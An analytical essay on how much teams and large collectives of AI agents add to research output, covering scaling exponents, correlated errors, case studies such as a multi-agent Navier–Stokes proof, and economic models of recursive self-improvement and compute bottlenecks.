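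Anthropic tested much larger teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the results in the model's system card. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than ten or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. On these tasks, the extra agents made the work faster. If the scores were already close to the maximum, though, the tests could not have shown whether the larger team could do more.

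A team of agents may not even be faster than a lone agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compares lone agents with teams whose leader created four or five workers. The teams wrote better programs but cost much more, and teams whose leader had to wait for the workers took about 3.5 times as long as a lone agent. The teams' advantage was largest on easy tasks, whereas a developer building a team for hard research would want it to be largest on hard ones. The lone agents used tools about 20 times per task, against at least 44 for the teams, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work.

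### Why identical copies add less

An extra copy can contribute another attempt or another opinion. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives the 63% chance mentioned earlier. If p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many copies try.

An average success rate can hide this difference. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across a large set of problems. It may have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 100 copies would solve about 63% of them. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case 100 copies would solve no more problems than one would.

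Real results can come closer to the second case. Park and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out the rules themselves. Lone agents attempted each game 64 times and completed all of a game's levels in about 0.5% of all attempts. If every game had been equally hard, they should have completed about seven games at least once, but they completed three.

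The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. Without a reliable check, the copies may have to vote, and voting magnifies any tendency they share. If the copies choose independently between two answers, a majority of 101 will be right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

Copies' errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. When researchers average n equally accurate estimates, they are worth only as much as

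n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten opinions are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of opinions can be worth more than five, because the limit is 1/ρ.

| Number of copies | Chance of a success if p = 1% | Chance of a success if p = 0.01% | Independent opinions if ρ = 0.05 | Independent opinions if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 16.8 | 4.8 |
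| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 19.6 | just under 5 |

The opinions formula is Amdahl's law with the correlation ρ in place of the serial share, so a 5% correlation limits a group's judgement as much as a 5% serial share limits its speed.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so better models may add less to one another's judgement.

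The 60% figure comes from comparing different models and is not a value of ρ. Copies of one model share every gap in its training, though they can differ because an operator usually has the model choose its words partly at random. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, examines requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar responses. Copies asked to suggest research directions might likewise produce many versions of a few ideas.

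Discussion can make agents' errors more alike. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which agents followed an incorrect majority, or compromised between an expert's answer and a worse one. Li and colleagues describe another experiment in which agents reached the correct answer, then abandoned it to agree with the group.

Giving the copies different characters does not seem to solve the problem. Li and colleagues assigned each agent a personality, a set of beliefs and an area of expertise, then removed these one at a time or all together. The changes affected accuracy, but it still declined in larger teams. Assigning a copy expertise in statistics may change what it pays attention to without adding to its knowledge of statistics.

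Mixing different models adds different knowledge, but it may also add weaker models. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Wenzhe Li and colleagues found that combining several answers from the best single model usually worked better than combining answers from different models. On one test of how well models follow instructions, the advantage was 6.6%.

The opinions formula shows how this trade-off works. If ten copies each have a typical error of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a typical error of 7.4. Ten different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would do better if each had a typical error of 13, because their average would have a typical error of 6.9. If each had a typical error of 15, their average would have a typical error of 7.9, and the developer should keep the copies.

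Giving agents different parts of the work has had better results than giving them different personalities. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a defined part of a long programming task, sets requirements for that part, and has the agents review a shared record. The system raised the share of tasks completed by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models. The comparison tested the whole system, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from the reviews.

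### When copies build on one another's discoveries

Neither formula accounts for one copy using another's findings. Park and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, designed their experiments to measure that benefit. Their teams had no leader or assigned roles. The agents shared a folder containing a log of their findings, including failures, and a record of their scores.

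The rules discouraged the copies from all taking the same approach. Each agent had to claim a different approach before it started. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep some variation of its own.

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, teams of five completed 8.0% of their attempts, while the best of five separate agents completed 2.2%. Park and colleagues calculate that matching the team of five would take 33 separate agents, and matching a team of three would take 13. They suggest that the benefit of communication grows with team size, though they tested only these two sizes.

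The figure of 33 depends heavily on two rare successes. Lone agents completed three games, but two of them only once each in 64 attempts. If they had completed each of those two games twice, about 21 separate agents would have been enough. The figure is also an average, and results differed widely between games. On those two games, 33 separate agents would have done better than the team, but on a game called LP85 they would have achieved nothing.

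LP85 is the best evidence that a team can do something its members cannot do alone. Lone agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. A lone agent might still succeed occasionally, but 64 failures make a success rate above about 4.6% unlikely. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 21% of the time. A single agent allowed five times the usual number of moves also fell short of the teams, never getting above 10%.

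The advantage disappeared when the agents had too few resources. Five agents sharing the budget of one did worse than a lone agent on both games where Park and colleagues tested this. Agents working separately were also ahead of the team until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Reading messages and choosing an approach takes effort at the start, before any agent has a discovery worth sharing.

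Using a better model would have improved results more than putting Sonnet 4.6 in teams did. All the teams' complete successes came from four of the 25 games. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on this test.

The second task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three and 60 lone agents each worked for three hours, so both groups had 180 agent-hours. The best lone agent's program filled 88.3% of the space on average and the best team's filled 94.5%, compared with a previous record of 89.4%. When 12 lone agents using the same model had up to 72 hours each, the best reached only 89.1%.

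In the winning team, three agents developed one idea in turn. The first proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its own program was slow and barely improved the score for half an hour. The second had the same weights as the first, but it made the idea work. It rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and got a more thorough search to run within the time limit. The third, also with the same weights, extended the rule so that touching the walls of the box counted too.

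Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also worked together for 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognised handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes. The best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

All three tasks gave the agents a reliable score, so they could tell which discoveries to adopt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not show which partial solution is better, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Many research problems are more like Terminal-Bench, because a promising idea can look worse than the standard method until someone has worked on it for months.

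Agents can sometimes create their own check. In *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), several agents each wrote a repair for a fault in a program and a test to detect the fault. The system ran every test on every repair, so five agents would produce 25 results, and each agent used the results to improve its work. This raised the score by 9.0% over single agents. A randomly chosen agent's final work scored 84.4%, against 86.4% for the selected work, so the exchange improved the typical answer as well as the best one. The exchange would help less if every agent misunderstood the fault in the same way, because the wrong repair would then pass their tests.

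A team may also gain more as the task grows. In a route-planning experiment in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), three agents that each handled part of a map met the target in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 32 for a lone agent. When the task covered two floors, a team of six met both targets in 19 runs, compared with nine for the lone agent. The best of six agents working separately met both in 16. Having six agents therefore accounted for seven of the team's ten additional successes, and communication for the other three.

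### Testing Ord's exponent

Toby Ord's estimate of λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, between 0.5 and 0.7, comes from comparing how many tokens teams and lone agents need to reach the same performance. In a passage quoted by Clark, Ord reports that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, or half as many per agent. If a lone agent needs T tokens, a team of N agents with a parallel exponent of λ needs

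tokens per agent = T / N^λ

total tokens = T × N^(1 − λ)

When each of four agents uses half as many tokens as a lone agent, 4^λ = 2, so λ is 0.5. An exponent of 0.7 would mean each agent needed 38% as many tokens as the lone agent, and the team about 1.5 times as many in total. The team finishes in half the time only if all its agents can write continuously. If they have to wait for one another, as in the slow coding teams, λ measured in hours will be lower than λ measured in tokens.

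A team of agents can do better than one agent that gets all the team's tokens, although an exponent below 1 implies otherwise. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares one agent working for 12 hours on a machine-learning task with two agents working together for six. The lone agent averaged 52.7 points and the team 57.4. The lone agent had reached 52.0 after six hours, so it gained only 0.7 points in the second six.

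The team's advantage came mostly from having a second attempt, since the better of two separate six-hour agents averaged 57.6. However, the lone agents had planned for 12 hours and might have worked differently if they had expected only six. Park and colleagues' results contradict the formula more clearly, because their team on LP85 beat both a lone agent with the same total budget and the best of five separate agents.

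Anthropic's results depart from a constant exponent in the other direction. With a constant λ between 0.5 and 0.7, ten agents would need 3.2 to 5 times as long as 100 to do the same work, so they would take 6.3 to 10 hours to match what 100 agents had done in two. If the larger team kept working, the smaller one would never catch up. If the ten agents did catch up while the larger team was still running, that team must have almost stopped improving, and its extra agents were by then adding almost nothing.

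The exponent therefore varies with the budget as well as the task. It can be low when agents have barely enough tokens to coordinate, and exceed 1 when a lone agent is stuck and another's discovery would help it continue. It falls towards zero when the team has done all it can. Ord's range may apply in between, when a lone agent is still making steady progress. Understanding AI suggests that AI research could have a higher exponent than this range, because its tasks are long and agents can check their progress along the way.

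Ord had hoped to find a lower value. According to Clark's summary of Ord's post, an exponent in this range makes collectives more likely to raise the chance of an intelligence explosion than to lower it. That conclusion requires the exponent to hold for teams far larger than four. If it did, going from four agents to 10,000 would multiply their output by between 50 and 240. If the gains stopped at ten agents, output would less than double.

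## Large agent collectives in research, and what cannot be copied

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working together had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Other large collectives have analysed biological data and written hundreds of papers. These cases show what copying can do at scale, although none was a controlled test.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

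The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

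OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They assigned groups of agents to all the open problems, asking some groups to prove a statement and others to disprove it. They also included some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).

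The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising prize problem, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas, then used them to guide the groups' further work. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

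The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 of them ran throughout and did all this work, each wrote about 41 tokens per second and sent a message every 20 minutes, compared with every minute and a half for the agents in the Minecraft colony. The Navier–Stokes agents also did far more work per message, writing about 48,000 tokens per message sent.

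OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best released model. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The reasoning is therefore unlikely to contain a hidden mistake, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the translated statement matches the official problem. When OpenAI announced the result, nobody outside the company had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem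 In 88 Hours*. OpenAI does not plan to claim the prize.

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had meanwhile solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, although the company says its model solved the Euler problem in a completely different way. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even without such data, the rumour was useful because it suggested that problems this difficult could now be solved.

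### How much did the extra agents contribute?

Noam Brown gives most of the credit to the new model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he told Patel, according to Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried it with 1,000 because running thousands of agents is expensive.

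A result may depend on both the model and the number of agents, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ten thousand copies of a much weaker model might have found nothing, and one copy of the new model might have taken far too long. The table shows how long smaller groups would have needed to do the same amount of effective work, assuming the problem allowed steady progress and λ did not vary with group size.

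| Agents | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 18 days | 12 days |
| 100 | 1 year | 3 months | 37 days |
| 1 | 100 years | 6.3 years | 1 year |

If Brown meant that 1,000 agents would have been nearly as fast, adding more agents beyond that number must have helped very little. For example, if 1,000 agents had needed 100 hours instead of 88, λ would be only about 0.06 between 1,000 and 10,000 agents. If he meant only that 1,000 agents would have found the proof eventually, λ could be much higher.

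The Euler result took less than 1% as many agent-hours as Navier–Stokes, which supports his view of the model. But OpenAI had chosen Euler as an easier problem, and the Navier–Stokes agents started with the Euler solution. Without a second run on the same problem, we can't tell whether the larger group achieved anything that 100 agents could not.

### One gene for each agent

OpenAI compared a large collective of agents with a single agent in a study of mouse brain cells with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that thousands of agents used GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, to examine data from experiments that disrupted different genes. Each agent took one genetic change, studied how the cells responded, and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The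 researchers then combined the agents' findings.

The agents finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that people reviewing the changes one at a time could have taken several months to a year. One finding concerned DCTN1, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare disease that can cause symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting the gene made the genes that produce cholesterol more active. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells that could not move cholesterol properly made more of it. Scientists still have to test the idea in the laboratory.

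In a blind comparison, human experts preferred the collective's reports to a single agent's 75% of the time. On the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 scientific references and the collective cited more than 700. Eleven references are too few to cover thousands of genetic changes in much depth, although more references do not necessarily make a report better.

The single agent in the comparison appears to have had less total computation than the collective. If there were 2,000 genetic changes and each took an agent 32 minutes, a single agent studying them one after another would need about 44 days, and might then write an equally good report. The task is almost ideal for copies because no agent has to wait for another's result, so λ could be close to 1 until every gene has its own agent. Any further agents would have to repeat or check existing work.

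### Twelve weeks of papers written by agents

Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories took part in a longer trial on alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing research papers. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* says they produced 936 studies with code and data. They criticised one another's plans, repeated calculations and publicly withdrew mistaken claims. One laboratory started a journal whose authors, editors and reviewers were all agents, and the reviewers reran experiments as well as reading the papers.

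Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable recent papers by people, without knowing who had written them.

| Quality (out of 10) | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty of ideas | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance of results | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may favour papers written the way an AI would write them, which could have inflated the agents' scores for rigour. Such a bias would make the lower scores for novelty and importance more convincing, since it would have raised those scores too. The agents often chose familiar subjects or slightly changed an existing test, as one would expect from many similar minds choosing topics separately.

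Nobody ran the trial with 100 agents, so we don't know whether they would have produced a tenth as many papers or almost as many new ideas. People set the general directions, provided the computing power and limited the budgets, and afterwards they had to work out which papers deserved attention.

### What a thousand more copies would still lack

The mouse study depended on experiments that people had already done on millions of cells. More agents could have examined the results more thoroughly, but they could not have disrupted another gene without a laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Adding physicists does not increase the number of experiments a particle accelerator can run in a year.

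Copies can produce some of their own training data. They can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers a computer can check, and use them to train the next model. Games allow something similar, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess with four hours of training. But this works best where answers are easy to check, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* discusses. A million copies can write a million plans for treating a disease, but without trials nobody knows which ones work. Today's models also need much more data than people do to learn something new, so developers may have to find better learning methods before copies can advance quickly in fields where answers are hard to check.

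Judgement about what to study, and when to give up on an idea, is harder to classify. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' judgement by giving them the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. MINT Research reports that the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon poor approaches, and used their resources badly.

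The test covered only two papers and used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both less capable than the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Beforehand, twelve of the study's authors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, so the failures did not surprise most of them.

Poor judgement limits a collective because every copy has it. However, a developer that trained a model with better judgement could copy that improvement to the whole collective at once, which it could not do with a particle accelerator. Arvind Narayanan, one of the organisers of the test, doubts that AI can improve itself just by trying many small changes, but says he is open to the possibility that the limits on judgement will shift quickly. Patel is more optimistic. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models already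 excel at, where persistence uncovers many easy improvements that people have missed.

People still make most of the important decisions at OpenAI. The company says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what its agents write. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human help.

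Naam points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If a project consisted of 20 such tasks and any failure ruined it, the agents would finish it unaided about 5% of the time. Real projects are more forgiving, since an agent can try again after a mistake, provided somebody or something notices it.

### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

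Research on AI itself needs chips both to run the AI systems doing the research and to test their ideas. Using OpenAI's own data, Naam reports that token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. He uses this to show what can happen when one input grows much faster than the rest.

The text of OpenAI's report confirms that both numbers rose but gives neither figure, so Naam presumably took them from its charts. The report counts experiments per "active experimenter", which may exclude staff who use agents but run no experiments. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

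Putting Naam's figures straight into the formula for λ gives a value of about 0.1. But this treats tokens as the only labour, when people were doing most of the work at first. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. If their working time had risen 124-fold, they had started at only 0.025 days. Human and agent labour together would then have risen fourfold, from 1.025 days to 4.1. On that basis, a 1.6-fold increase in experiments implies a λ of about 0.34.

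Even that figure rests on the assumptions that an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's and that agents' working time grew as fast as their token use. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of progress. Better planning might let a researcher learn more from one experiment than she used to from three, or agents might make it so easy to start experiments that people run many useless ones.

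Faster engineering also has a limited effect if other work continues at the old pace. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives this result if engineering accounts for about a third of the time progress takes.

### Can better software pay for more researchers?

Better AI software lets the same chips run more copies, which can then improve the software further. Economists can describe this loop with the equation they use for human research, where A now stands for the efficiency of the software and R for the number of copies doing research:

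growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If the hardware stays the same and doubling A lets it run twice as many copies, R is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each improvement adds more research than it takes to overcome the rising difficulty. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. If β is greater, progress slows.

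Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. The second then takes about eight and a half months, and the third takes six. Infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half years. This is a singularity in the same sense as in the fluid equations, but physical limits would prevent A from actually becoming infinite.

The key question is therefore whether λ/β is above 1. The ratio is estimated at about 5 for computer chips, where an 18-fold increase in researchers kept density doubling for decades, and about 0.3 for the whole American economy. For AI software, it could be above or below 1.

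Tom Cunningham and colleagues address this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR introduced in July 2026. They divide the growth rate of software by that of research effort, so they do not need λ. The result depends on what counts as effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. If research effort doubles every year, the ratio is about 1.6 and growth accelerates. If effort includes computing power and grows 4.5-fold a year, as training compute does, the ratio is about 0.7 and the loop cannot sustain itself.

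Eth and Davidson assume that λ is 1, and Chan and colleagues assume that it is about 1.4. Naam disputes their models and expects logarithmic returns on hard problems. If output is proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents, λ falls from about 0.11 with 10,000 agents to 0.05 with a billion.

The next table shows how fast software would be improving after ten doublings of efficiency, relative to its starting rate, if the developer began with 10,000 agents and added no hardware. It uses the same two made-up values of β for each assumption.

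| Assumption about extra researchers | Rate after ten doublings if β = 0.4 | Rate after ten doublings if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (λ ≈ 1.4) | about 880 times as fast | 55 times as fast |
| Eth and Davidson (λ = 1) | 64 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| Middle of Ord's range (λ = 0.6) | 4 times as fast | a quarter as fast |
| Naam (logarithmic) | a ninth as fast | less than 1% as fast |

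Chan and colleagues' assumption allows an explosion at both values of β. Under Ord's, it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and Naam's rules one out at both values. An exponent as high as 1.4 would require researchers to make one another more productive, which might happen in a small team but seems unlikely among thousands of similar copies. Logarithmic returns may be too pessimistic, because the experiments behind them mostly measured test scores rather than the progress of a research programme. A range like Ord's seems the most reasonable starting point, but his estimate comes from much smaller teams.

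More hardware can speed up research even if the software feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, with a tenfold gain from efficiency and the rest from more chips. This would immediately multiply research output by about seven if λ is 0.6, or by 1.4 if λ is 0.1, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

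### What happens when experiments run short

The table assumes that copies are all that research needs. If they also need computing time for experiments, and the hardware is fixed, a doubling of copies leaves each with half as much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this objection using a formula that economists call a CES production function, which describes how well one input can replace another. A simple version is

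effective research = (½R^(−q) + ½K^(−q))^(−1/q)

where R is the number of copies and K is the computing time for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. A larger q means that extra copies are worse at making up for a shortage of experiments. If K stays at 1, no number of copies can increase effective research by more than 2^(1/q) times.

| Value of q | Most that unlimited copies can add with K fixed |
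|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much research |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| Close to 0 | No practical limit |

A small change in q makes a large difference. In Eth and Davidson's row of the earlier table, software improves 64 times as fast after ten doublings if β is 0.4. If q is 0.2, it improves only about two-thirds as fast as at the start, and if q is 1, an eighth as fast. Economists usually estimate such numbers from industries where labour and equipment change modestly, and no industry has ever multiplied its staff a thousandfold while keeping the same equipment.

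Copies might get round a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. They could test ideas on smaller models, catch mistakes before a large run, or stop a run as soon as it looked hopeless. Better software would also let the same chips train more experimental models, so K would rise along with A. The sceptic in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* replies that such savings eventually run out, while finding new ideas keeps requiring more experiments. Some discoveries may also appear only in models close to full size, which take a lot of compute to train however well the experiments are planned.

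Training time also limits growth. In the equation, every improvement produces new copies at once, but a developer may have to train a new model first. If training and testing take three months, the loop can repeat only four times a year, however many researchers take part. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot reach a singularity unless this "generation time" falls rapidly towards zero. It also identifies a kind of growth that stays faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. A developer could therefore see progress accelerate for years without a singularity.

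### Is a bottleneck already visible?

METR looked for a speedup inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

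METR considers the staff's answers very weak evidence because they came from quick informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the two figures need not conflict. If AI made half of the company's research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Because the unchanged half would then take up most of the time, even making the staff 100 times as productive at the other half would make the whole just under twice as fast.

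METR saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within a year, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and has no confidence in that conclusion. Readers cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than the models' abilities. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so compute alone probably does not explain the acceleration. But progress could depend on compute continuing to grow, in which case copies on fixed hardware would achieve much less.

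Brown doubts that collectives will speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but does not rule out a threefold gain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the growth models rest on weak data and may have the wrong form, and recommends targeted experiments. To change one input at a time, a developer could give similar research teams different numbers of agents but the same computing time for experiments, then repeat the comparison with more computing time. The first comparison would show how much extra copies add, and the second would show how much a lack of experiments limits that gain.
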